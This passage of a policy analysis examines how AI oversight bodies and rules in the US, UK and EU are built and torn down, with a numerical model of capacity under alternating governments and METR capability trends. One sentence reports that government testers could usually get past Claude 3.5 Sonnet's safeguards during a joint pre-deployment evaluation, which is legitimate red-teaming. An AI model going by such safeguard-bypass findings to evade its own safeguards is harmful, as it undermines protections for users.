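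Courts have not settled how strict the bar is. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has read "substantially the same" narrowly, which would leave agencies room to regulate the same subject in a different way.

### Emptying a body whose statute still stands

An oversight duty is hardest to undo when it is set in statute, because opponents need the same majorities to repeal it as supporters needed to pass it. But if the statute has an expiry date, as the Defense Production Act does, opponents can end it by blocking its renewal. A duty can also remain in law without being carried out. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review that found public records confirming implementation of fewer than 40 percent of 45 federal AI requirements.

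The simplest way to disable a public body is to stop funding it. Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 by ending its funding, though the statute that created it is still law. Even a Congress that supports an agency may fund it late. The Commerce Department's 2026 funding, which includes NIST's, became law on 23 January 2026, nearly four months into the financial year (House Committee on Appropriations, *Advancing American Strength*, 2026).

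The 1974 law against impoundment still lets a president ask Congress to cancel funds and withhold them for 45 days while Congress decides. If the request arrives fewer than 45 days before the financial year ends, the funds can expire before Congress has acted, which is called a pocket rescission. Trump tried this in August 2025 with $4.9 billion of foreign aid, and the following month the Supreme Court let him keep about $4 billion of it frozen while the legal challenge continued. Congress directed at most $10 million to the US centre for AI testing for 2026, so little by comparison that it could disappear this way without much notice.

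Layoffs take a little longer. Most permanent federal employees are entitled to 60 days' written notice before a formal layoff, but agencies can dismiss probationary staff much faster. Only Congress can abolish the Education Department, but in July 2025 the Supreme Court let the department dismiss nearly 1,400 people, a large part of its workforce, while lower courts were still deciding whether the dismissals were legal. If employees eventually win such a case, many will already have found other jobs.

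Until 2026, Congress could also protect some agencies by limiting the president's power to fire their leaders. At the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, five commissioners served fixed terms, and the president could remove one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). Trump fired Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter anyway, and on 29 June 2026 the Court sided with him, six to three.

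Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter* overruled the 1935 case. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove those who use it. The FTC uses that power when it issues binding regulations, decides cases and sues in federal court. Dozens of other commissions have similar protections, which now look doubtful. On the same day, the Court upheld protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, citing the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

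The ruling changes little for the US centre, which sits inside a department that the president already controls. It matters more for any independent AI regulator that Congress might create. The president could probably dismiss at will the members of a commission with power to make rules for AI companies or take them to court, since such a commission could hardly claim an exception based on a history like the Federal Reserve's.

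The Congressional Research Service lists quorum rules, which stop a commission from acting with too few members, among the options still open to Congress. These rules would give the Senate some leverage, since it could refuse to confirm the president's nominees. But they could also backfire, because a president who wanted an AI commission to do nothing could fire enough of its members and nominate no replacements. Trump's removal of a member of the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025 left the board without a quorum for most of that year, so it could not decide cases.

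*Slaughter* does not in itself favour deregulation, because a president who wanted stricter oversight could also fire commissioners who resisted it. But the president can fire a commissioner in a day, while a permanent replacement needs Senate confirmation, so it is easier to stop a commission from working than to redirect it.

### When the law favours less oversight

Advocates of deregulation also worry that executive orders are easy to undo. During Trump's first term, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *What Do the Midterms Mean for Regulatory Reform?* warned that his reforms, including an order that agencies remove two regulations for each new one, could easily be overturned because Congress had not put them into law. Biden revoked that order on his first day in office. A later president could revoke Trump's 2025 order on American AI dominance just as easily.

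The law favours deregulation only where oversight rests on a weaker legal instrument than the one that removes or blocks it. Executive orders alone do not create this imbalance, because if one president creates a reporting duty by order and the next revokes it by order, a third can restore it. But if Congress voids a reporting regulation under the Congressional Review Act, the repeal has the force of a statute, and an agency needs a new statute before it can issue a similar rule. A federal law forbidding states to regulate AI would have a similar effect.

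The mismatch can also favour oversight. For example, a statute requires AI inventories, so a president who disliked them could tell officials to do them badly but would need Congress to end the requirement.

The absence of oversight does not rest on any legal instrument. When a president revokes an order that imposes a duty, companies are free of it at once, but revoking an order that promotes deregulation creates no duty until somebody writes one. This is the best legal argument for reversal asymmetry. It does not establish a ratchet, in which each reversal moves the starting point for the next, because policy cannot go below having no duty, and a second revocation would return it to the same place as the first. The law moves the starting point only when someone puts the absence of oversight into a stronger instrument, as Congress does each time it uses the Congressional Review Act against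 a regulation.

### Whether revocation should be easy

Some of what looks like fragility is democracy working as intended. Voters who elect a president to change a policy can reasonably expect it to change, and a policy that outlives every election lets past majorities govern present ones. Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting in part in *State Farm*, thought a change of administration was a perfectly reasonable basis for an agency to reconsider the costs and benefits of its rules. Roberts relied on a similar idea in *Slaughter*, writing that officials the president can remove remain "accountable to the President, and the President to the people", as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*.

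The argument is stronger for AI because early rules are likely to contain mistakes. Gaikwad and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report, which describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed. Easy revocation makes the first error easier to correct. Biden's order tied reporting to the amount of computing used in training. If that turned out to be a poor guide to danger, a president could fix it without waiting for Congress.

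The usual argument against making rules easy to undo is that people need to know what the rules will be. *Federalist* No. 62, usually credited to James Madison, argues that constantly changing laws discourage merchants from investing in new ventures and give an advantage to the wealthy few who can keep track of the changes. Industry can also be harmed. The Regulatory Review warns that Congress may have put existing oil and gas leases in doubt by treating old land plans as rules. An AI company that hired a team to meet a reporting duty that was then removed would have less reason to prepare for the next one.

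*Fox* is a sensible compromise between these positions. It lets a new government change policy without proving its predecessor wrong, but requires better reasons where people have relied on the old policy. A president who revokes an executive order faces no comparable requirement.

The democratic argument supports making policy easy to change, which includes making it easy to adopt. It conflicts with the Congressional Review Act's (CRA's) bar on similar rules, which binds later majorities unless they can pass a statute. The argument is also less reassuring to voters who want more oversight. To make a reporting regulation safe from the CRA, the Biden administration would have had to finish it by mid-August 2024, about three years and seven months after Biden took office. It began work on one only in the last fifteen months of his term.

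## Why an AI safety institute takes years to build

A government can announce an AI safety institute quickly, but before the institute can publish a credible model test, it needs a legal basis, money, a director, technical staff, security clearances, computers, access to companies' models, and trusted testing methods. The American and British institutes each took about a year to get from announcement to first published test, and both were still small then.

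### Which steps have to wait for others

The legal basis took the least time. The US institute used powers the Commerce Department already had, and the British taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute was part of the science department. The European Commission created its AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). Opening without a statute saves time but makes a body more vulnerable. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* described the US institute as established only "on a temporary basis". Congress was still working on a statute in June 2026, when a House committee advanced a bill to put the federal AI security centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

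An institute needs money before it can do most of its hiring. The British government announced its taskforce in April 2023 with £100 million in funding, two months before it named a chair, Computer Weekly reported. The US Commerce Department had still disclosed little about where its institute's funding would come from when it appointed the institute's leaders three months after the launch, according to a news report that Longterm Wiki reproduces.

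A director can start before officials settle the budget, but a long vacancy slows later hiring because senior researchers want to know whom they will work for. After Chris Fall left the US centre in July 2026, the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre still had no permanent leader in November (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*).

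Security clearances come late because officials can only vet people they have already chosen, and vetting for top-secret work usually takes months. A tester doesn't need classified information to check whether a model writes working malware, but may need it to judge the model's answers about nuclear weapons. The US institute partly avoided the wait in November 2024, when its national security taskforce brought in experts from the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy (2024), many of whom already had clearances.

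An institute can arrange computing and access to models while it hires staff. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), as the British body was then called, worked with the prime minister's data science team to get the computing it needed. Computing is also a small part of the cost. IFP, a think tank, estimated that a fully equipped US centre would cost $84 million a year, and budgeted computing at 8 percent of the amount for staff and overheads.

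Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce waited longer for access to AI models than the companies' promises suggested. Several large AI companies committed in June 2023 to giving it early access, but at the end of October it was still working with them to secure that access, according to its second report (2023).

An institute needs both staff and models to run tests, though staff can practise on models that are already public. Other researchers' trust comes last, because they need to see the methods and several rounds of results before they can judge whether the tests work. The pace therefore depends mostly on how quickly an institute can use its funding to hire staff, and how quickly those staff can develop tests. Signing access agreements early saves little time if the institute has no staff to use them.

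### Three timelines

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | November 2023 | April 2023 | January 2024 |
| First leader named | February 2024 | June 2023 | By June 2024 |
| Access to models | Agreements with two companies, August 2024 | Companies' promise, June 2023 | Compulsory from August 2026 |
| First published test | November 2024 | May 2024 | None apparent by December 2026 |
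| Time from announcement to test | About 12 months | About 13 months | Over 34 months so far |
| Staff | About 30 in January 2025 | Over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 | About 140 in 2026, some 40 of them on safety |
| Money | Up to $10 million appropriated for 2026 | £100 million at the start | Part of the Commission's budget |

The British institute published its first results in May 2024, from tests it had run in April on models already public. By then it had also tested one frontier model before its release, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, but had not published those findings.

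NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and the US institute published its first test three months later. It ran the test jointly with the British institute, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes separate but complementary tests of biology, hacking, software development and the model's safeguards. The American team used 40 public hacking challenges, and the model solved 32.5 percent of them, slightly fewer than the best model they compared it with. The British team used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. Private challenges take longer to assemble but are more informative, because a developer may have trained its model, even by accident, on public ones. Both teams could usually get past the safeguards.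 They called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

The EU AI Office is more an enforcer than a laboratory, so its lack of published tests is not a failure in itself, but it was slow to fill the posts that matter most for testing. It planned to start work on 16 June 2024 with more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Agence Europe reported in *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024) that at launch the Office had filled every leading position except head of AI safety and chief scientific adviser.

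The European Commission first looked inside the EU institutions for a lead scientific adviser to its AI Office, found nobody suitable and opened the search to outsiders in October 2024, according to Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser*. Euronews (2025) found that the post was still empty the following May. Alessandro Abate of Oxford University held the post by the time enforcement of the AI Act rules began in August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

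The office had about 140 staff in 2026, with around 40 on AI safety (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The European Commission (2026) expects to offer about 40 more contract posts for enforcement during 2027. That may still be too few. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

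### How much money and hiring rules explain

The richer British institute took at least as long as the American one to publish its first test, but the Americans started about half a year later and had an experienced partner for theirs. The difference in staffing is clearer. The British had more than 30 technical researchers within a year of their chair's arrival, while the US institute had about 30 employees of all kinds after 14 months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025).

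The gap then widened. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the British institute had more than three times the staff and almost six times the funding of its US counterpart in 2026. Other estimates put its funding at up to eight or ten times the US centre's, partly because some leave out a $10 million loan that the US centre received for 2025 and 2026. The British institute's findings also seem to reach developers more often. Transformer noted that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, but none that the US centre found.

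The UK's science department employed one frontier AI researcher when Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, took over the taskforce in June 2023. Hogarth (2023) reported that the research team had 50 years of combined experience in the field after eleven weeks and 150 by late October. A few senior professors can add decades to such a total, so these figures exaggerate the growth in headcount. Hogarth still found recruiting leading researchers the hardest part of the job because the taskforce could not match company salaries.

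Ian Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister, and the government promised his AI taskforce the "agility and delegated authority" of its pandemic-era Vaccine Taskforce, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. But the AI taskforce followed the same Treasury controls and conflict-of-interest rules as the rest of its department, so its speed did not come from a full exemption from ordinary rules.

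Pay restricts hiring more in Washington. IFP budgeted $195,200 for a typical technical salary, which was the top of the general federal scale there in 2025, and thought senior researchers would need special pay above that. Money seems to have been less of a problem for the EU. The scientific adviser's basic salary was about €13,500 to €15,000 a month, but only EU citizens could apply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (2024). The office had more staff than either institute but still spent at least eleven months without an adviser, which suggests that hiring rules can cause delay even when money is available.

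This evidence covers only two institutes and a regulator, and Britain had advantages besides money. The prime minister wanted results to show at an international summit in November 2023, and moved a senior official from Downing Street to run the taskforce's daily work.

### What a teardown destroys

An institute's published methods survive its closure better than the rest of its work. In May 2024 the British institute released Inspect, its software for running model tests, for anyone to use. Anyone who has the software would keep it if the institute closed.

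Methods do go out of date, though. IFP expects test suites to last many years without major changes, which looks optimistic for hacking tests. In the 2024 joint test, Claude solved 36 percent of the British challenges at "apprentice" level. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) reports that by April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. A government that resumed testing after four years would still have useful software but would probably have to write harder tests.

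Trained people also tend to stay in the field, but often move to another institution. Friederike Grosse-Holz moved from the British institute to the EU AI Office, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. But Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, was still head of AI safety at the US centre in mid-2026, more than a year after the change of president.

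Teams are harder to replace. The Trump administration cut a third of the staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects critical infrastructure, and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). A June 2026 order from Trump made the agency partly responsible for setting up classified tests of frontier models but did not explain who would do the work. Even if CISA hired as many people as it had lost, the new staff would have to learn which colleagues to call and which of the old systems worked.

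Security clearances lapse when people leave the jobs that require them. The US government has usually been able to restore a clearance without a full new investigation if the person returns within about two years, so clearing staff again takes much more work after a four-year gap than after a short one. Companies' trust also depends on personal relationships, because a developer needs to believe that the testers will keep its unreleased model secret.

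An institute can lose outsiders' trust even if it keeps its staff. In June 2026 the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that the administration had told the US centre to stop publishing its test results (Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*). If a centre stops publishing, its staff can keep testing, but other researchers cannot check their work.

Rebuilding may also be harder than building was, because recruits remember what happened to their predecessors. At a congressional hearing reported by PYMNTS, the Democratic representative Suhas Subramanyam asked how the government could recruit for its new "Tech Force" after firing technologists, and said those still there were "very nervous". Damage could carry over into the next cycle this way, as the ratchet claim requires. Published methods make rebuilding easier, since a second institute does not have to invent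 them again. The US case does not show which effect is larger, because the centre never lost its whole team.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress dispersed an entire technical team when it closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995. It had created the office in 1972 to give members technical advice independent of the president's agencies and of lobbyists. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, approved its studies. For each study, the staff consulted a panel of outside experts and interested groups, then spent a year or two writing a report that set out options without recommending one. They produced about 750 reports, on subjects from acid rain to the reliability of lie detectors. In its last year, the office had about 140 permanent staff and cost about $22 million.

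Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 promising to cut Congress's own spending. One target was the Office of Technology Assessment, a small agency that few voters had heard of. Some Republicans distrusted the office because it had doubted that Reagan's missile defence plan could work. Others complained that its reports arrived too late to help with votes. The Republican representative Amo Houghton persuaded the House to keep a reduced version, but Congress closed the office in the final spending bill.

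Legally, reviving OTA required only an appropriation, because its statute was still in force. The House rejected one in 2018 by 217 votes to 195. In 2019 a Democratic House included $6 million for the office in its spending bill, but the Senate did not, and the final law left it out. The money would have come from the tight budget for Congress's own operations, and few members who had ever used an OTA report were still in office.

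The case for reviving the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) weakened further as the Government Accountability Office (GAO) took on part of its role. The GAO began making technology assessments in 2002 and set up a dedicated science team in 2019, which has since grown to more than a hundred people. Also in 2019, the National Academy of Public Administration completed a review for Congress and advised strengthening the GAO and the Congressional Research Service instead of recreating OTA.

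Congress has therefore regained much of the capacity it lost, but that took more than two decades, and GAO's team has no bipartisan board of legislators to choose its subjects. Democrats controlled both chambers from 2007 to 2011 and from 2021 to 2023 without reviving OTA. The loss of this one institution looks permanent, which is consistent with a ratchet. The parallel with AI testing is limited, because no industry lobbied for OTA's return and no security emergency made it urgent.

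### The argument for building before the need

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, argues in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the long build time is a reason for the government to start as soon as possible. Bullock thinks AI may have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. If it does, serious regulation may be necessary, and the federal government will almost certainly have to carry it out, because states lack the resources and cannot run national security projects. But the government cannot realistically build the expertise and institutions it would need in days or even months. Bullock was partly defending a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would authorise $100 million a year for the US centre.

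In their longer essay of April 2026, Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while hiring experts and collecting information from companies, so that they can regulate competently if necessary. They expect this work to take years. In a shorter version published on 6 July, Bullock (2026) cites the British institute's early successes as evidence that cultivating talent in government brings results.

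The fifth step follows only if building the capacity could take longer than the warning time before a danger arrives. The response to Mythos in April 2026 suggests that it could. According to IFP, the White House hastily assembled a taskforce in the days after the release, and CISA still had no access to the model weeks later.

Winter and Bullock themselves raise the objection that regulators with new tools will look for reasons to use them. They accept the risk and propose close supervision by elected officials. A harder problem for their argument is that capacity built early may not last until it is needed. If a later government disperses the team, the early spending will have bought only what survives. Bullock's partial answer is to put the powers in statute, so that they are available when the political will appears, even if the Commerce Department uses them badly at first. *Building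 AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026), from the Trump-allied America First Policy Institute, also recommends that Congress protect the centre's mission from "political turnover". However, Congress closed OTA even though it too had a statute.

Some governments have built technical bodies faster than Bullock's fourth step suggests. NASA opened on 1 October 1958, less than a year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, with about 8,000 staff. Nearly all of them came from an aeronautics agency founded in 1915, whose laboratories NASA also took over. Britain set up its Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020, and vaccinations began that December. The taskforce succeeded largely by placing early orders with companies that already had the scientists and much of the technology.

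The British AI taskforce hired its first researchers within weeks and worked with outside organisations that already knew how to test models, but it still took 11 months after its chair arrived to publish a result. All three bodies moved quickly because other people had already done much of the slow work. Bullock's claim is therefore about right for a government that starts with nothing, but too strong for one that can expand an existing agency or hire a team that already works together.

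This makes the survival of a small core important. Bullock told Transformer that Congress might do nothing for some time and then, after a scare, suddenly take an interest in enlarging the US centre. If the core survives, new money would go to an organisation that already has testers, tests and contacts at the companies. OTA's supporters, by contrast, were asking Congress to pay for an office whose staff had left more than twenty years earlier.

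## A numerical model of oversight under alternating governments

If an oversight body takes years to build and a party hostile to it may win the next election, the body can spend much of its life unfinished. A simple model illustrates roughly how much this matters, using round numbers that do not estimate any real institution.

Let capacity be a single number, from 0 for no working oversight to 1 for a body with all the staff, money, powers and trust it needs. Supportive and hostile governments alternate, each governing for T years. Under a supportive government, capacity rises at a constant rate that would take it from 0 to 1 in B years (the build time). Under a hostile government, it falls at a constant rate that would take it from 1 to 0 in D years (the teardown time).

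### What asymmetry does on its own

Suppose each government lasts four years, and building oversight capacity and dismantling it each take three. A supportive government that starts with no capacity reaches full capacity after three years and keeps it for the fourth. Its hostile successor takes three years to reduce capacity to zero, where it stays for the fourth. Over the eight-year cycle, capacity averages 50 percent.

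If dismantling takes only three months, the average falls to about 33 percent. If building also takes six years instead of three, the supportive government leaves office with oversight only two-thirds built, and the average falls to about 17 percent.

| Term (T) | Build time (B) | Teardown time (D) | Peak capacity | Average capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 3 years | 3 years | 100% | 50% |
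| 4 years | 3 years | 3 months | 100% | 33% |
| 4 years | 6 years | 3 months | 67% | 17% |
| 8 years | 3 years | 3 months | 100% | 41% |
| 8 years | 6 years | 3 months | 100% | 32% |

When building and teardown each fit within one term, the average is

1/2 − (B − D) / (4T)

So the average depends on the difference between the time it takes to build oversight and the time it takes to remove it, relative to the length of a term, and much less on the ratio between them. The ratio for Biden's reporting duty was about 90 to 1, but a power that takes three months to create and a day to remove would still average about 48 percent. Most of the loss comes from things that take years to build, such as a technical team.

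The formula also implies that adding a year to the teardown time raises the average as much as taking a year off the build time. With four-year terms, either change raises it by about six percentage points. Legal protections therefore have some value even if they only slow a hostile government down.

Longer terms reduce the effect because a supportive government has more time to use what it built. Bill Clinton, George W. Bush and Barack Obama each served eight years, but the presidency changed parties in 2017, 2021 and 2025, so recent American politics is closer to the less favourable rows of the table.

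Asymmetry lowers average capacity in this model, but it does not make capacity fall further with each cycle. Each hostile government reduces capacity to zero and each supportive one rebuilds from there, so every cycle is the same. Slow teardown is more likely to cause a decline over several cycles. Suppose building takes ten years and teardown eight. Each supportive term then adds 40 points and each hostile term removes 50, so a body that began at full strength peaks ten points lower every cycle. The decline ends once capacity reaches zero, after which every peak is 40 percent.

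### Adding memory

Capacity declines lastingly only if each teardown makes the next build harder. This could happen if recruits become wary, or if companies hesitate to share unreleased models with a body that may soon change hands. Suppose each teardown makes the next build take 1.5 times as long, so that successive builds take 3, 4.5, 6.75 and 10.1 years. With four-year terms and a three-month teardown, capacity peaks at 100, 89, 59 and 40 percent in successive cycles, and average capacity falls from 33 to 10 percent. The factor of 1.5 is invented, but any factor above one eventually makes capacity fall from cycle to cycle.

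*Statehood Without Capacity* (2026) describes a related trap in a formal model of fragmented states. State capacity wears out each year unless new investment replaces it, and fragmentation reduces investment. Unifying the state brings a smaller gain when less capacity remains, so a state that has let its capacity run down has less reason to attempt reform. An AI testing body could fall into the same trap if a new government decided that, with so few staff left, a modest budget increase would achieve too little to be worth a fight in Congress.

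Memory can also work in the other direction if a hostile government leaves something standing, such as a statute, a core team or a set of published tests. If the same amount is left every time, the next supportive government starts with more capacity, but later cycles repeat at that higher level. Capacity keeps rising from cycle to cycle only if each teardown leaves more than the last. In the table, "remnant" means the capacity a hostile government leaves behind.

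| What changes between cycles | Peak 1 | Peak 2 | Peak 3 | Peak 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (B = 6) | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Each build takes 1.5 times as long (B = 3 at first) | 100% | 89% | 59% | 40% |
| The same, but every teardown leaves a 20% remnant | 100% | 100% | 79% | 60% |
| Remnants grow: 10%, 20%, then 30% (B = 6) | 67% | 77% | 87% | 97% |

In the third row, every hostile government leaves the same 20 percent in place, which delays the decline but does not stop it. If build times kept lengthening, the peaks would keep falling towards that 20 percent.

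### How to tell a ratchet from a pendulum

A fast teardown and low average capacity fit both a ratchet and a pendulum, so telling them apart requires comparing one cycle with the next. The best single measure is rebuilding time. An observer could record the time between a supportive government's decision to fund a testing body and that body's first published test, then compare it with the previous attempt. If the second build takes about as long as the first, the pattern is a pendulum, but if it takes much longer with similar money and political support, the teardown did lasting damage. Peak capacity is a less sensitive measure. In the example with memory, the second build takes 50 percent longer, but the peak falls only from 100 to 89 percent because the first government finished building with a year to spare.

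An upward ratchet would mean that each hostile government leaves behind more oversight than the last one did, measured in staff, budget, legal powers and access to models. The US centre that survived after January 2025 is a fairly large remnant, but one case cannot show whether remnants are growing.

The evidence will accumulate slowly. Another president could begin a second build in January 2029 at the earliest, and under strict four-year alternation a hostile government would follow in 2033. Older institutions can provide some comparisons sooner. The Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress never revived, looks like an extreme case of a lengthened build time.

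### Why governments may build less when they expect to lose

The model treats build time as fixed, but a government can choose how much to spend on building, and it may spend less if it expects its opponents to inherit the result. The economists Besley and Persson worked out when this happens while studying why some states can tax and enforce contracts and others cannot (*The origins of state capacity*, 2009).

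The model has two groups and two periods. The group in power in the first period decides how much to invest in the state's ability to raise taxes and protect property. The investment pays off in the second period, when the other group may be in power. The governing group can spend the revenue on public goods that benefit everyone, such as defence, or transfer it to its own supporters. It chooses public goods only when they are valuable enough, for instance when there is a threat of war.

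In simplified notation, the expected value to the governing group of one more unit of future revenue is

(1 − h) × v + h × (q − s) × g

Here h is the probability that public goods will not be worth providing, in which case the next government will redistribute instead. v is the average net value of public goods to the group when they are worth providing, q is the group's chance of staying in power, s is its share of productive wealth, and g is how much more weight rulers give to their own supporters than to everyone else. A higher q raises the value of investing by h times g, because the group is less likely to end up paying for a tax office that its opponents use against it.

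To illustrate the size of this effect with invented numbers, let h be 0.8, v be 2, s be 0.5 and g be 1.2. A group with a 90 percent chance of staying in power values the extra revenue at 0.78, and a group with a 50 percent chance values it at 0.40. If the cost of building rises with the square of the amount built, the second group invests about half as much. In the oversight model, this would stretch the build time from three years to about six and cut average capacity from 33 to 17 percent.

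The parallel with AI oversight is flawed, though, because Besley and Persson rule out depreciation and disinvestment. In their model, a new government can misuse what it inherits but cannot tear it down, so their result fits conversion better than closure. A government that favours AI testing might hold back because it fears that its successor will use the testers to punish disfavoured companies. The prospect of closure would discourage investment simply because the benefits would end sooner.

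Their model also probably overstates the effect for a testing body. It assumes that all the benefits of investment arrive in the second period, but a government that hires testers in its first year can use their findings in its third. With strict alternation, q would be zero, and with the numbers above the governing group would build nothing, although real governments build things that they expect to hand over.

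The theory gives two reasons why they might. The penalty for turnover shrinks when politics is more representative, because rulers then favour their own supporters less. It also shrinks when both sides are likely to want the same public good. If Republicans and Democrats agree that the government must know whether a model can help build a bioweapon, h is small and neither party has much to fear from building an oversight body that the other may later control. A body that mainly checks for discrimination would be more exposed to a change of government, because the parties value that work differently.

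Besley and Persson do not test the claim about turnover statistically, and they knew of no systematic evidence on how turnover interacts with representation. As a historical illustration, they note that taxes rose from 16 to 20 percent of national income between 1715 and 1759, when the Whigs dominated the British Parliament, but one case cannot show that secure power caused the rise.

In a later model, from *External Threats, Political Turnover and Fiscal Capacity* (2020), a higher chance of turnover still reduces investment, but a lower chance does not always increase it. A greater risk of foreign conflict makes turnover less likely, but also makes a foreign power more likely to end up with whatever the government builds. Political stability alone therefore does not guarantee a short build time.

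A builder who fears a successor can also add safeguards instead of building less. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) models a government that weighs the everyday benefits of more administrative capacity against the chance that a future autocrat will abuse it. The government chooses how much capacity to create and can also pay for safeguards against abuse. For a testing body, these might include rules against using test results to reward political allies. Setting up such rules might lengthen the build a little, but it would give the builder less reason to limit capacity.

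If each teardown also leads politicians to expect another, either q or the institution's expected life falls with each cycle, and builders invest less each time. A downward ratchet needs this kind of dependence on past teardowns. If politicians already expect regular swings, turnover slows every build but does not make later builds slower than earlier ones.

### A moving target

Oversight capacity can return to its old level and still be less effective, because AI has changed in the meantime. One measure of that change is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, testers record how long human experts take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They then estimate the length of task at which a model would succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon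 refers to tasks that take human experts two hours, though the model may finish them much faster.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. About 17 months passed between the revocation of Biden's order in January 2025 and Trump's June 2026 order on classified testing. At the estimated rate, horizons would double 4.7 times in that period, growing about 26-fold. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, at about 50 minutes. Growth of 26 times would bring that to roughly 22 hours.

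A slower rate gives a much smaller gap. In January, METR (2026) reported a long-run doubling time of 196 days, which would mean about sixfold growth over the same period, to roughly five hours. But the measurements fit the faster rate better. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the bottom of that interval is slightly above the roughly five hours that the slower trend would have given for the best models several months later.

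The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a reanalysis by a blogger called ErnestScribbler, found that no change of method moved the doubling time by as much as 10 percent. A 10 percent error in either direction in METR's November figure for the doubling time would put growth over 17 months between about 20 and 38 times. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human completion times were systematically wrong.

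Multiplying task length by the same factor also does not always raise difficulty by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, so models could pass through that range quickly. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each multiplication of the time. The 17-month gap started at about 50 minutes, above that range, so this problem should not inflate it much.

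A stronger objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. A factor of 26 is therefore a poor guide to how much more useful AI became in an office. It may be a better guide to some of the dangers that testers look for, such as breaking into a computer system, because that task has a clear test of success, like the ones METR measures.

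The 26-fold growth is also an upper limit on what the United States missed, because the US centre kept testing models throughout. During a full four-year halt, horizons would grow about 175-fold even at the slower rate of doubling every 196 days, and the last test suite from before the halt would be nearly useless for measuring the newest models.

Even a testing body with continuous funding has to keep writing harder tests as models improve. METR never stopped work, but in May 2026 it warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Part of the decline in what old tests can detect therefore has nothing to do with elections. This affects the test for a ratchet, since a second build might take longer than the first only because the models are harder to evaluate. To separate this from the effect of dismantling, an observer would need to compare the rebuilt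 institution with one that operated without a break, such as the British institute if its funding continues.

AI might eventually shorten the time it takes to build oversight by writing the tests itself, but in late 2026 it could not yet do this reliably. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research and judged none good enough to use. But the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, came close to the required standard, which every model had clearly missed a year earlier.

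### What the model leaves out

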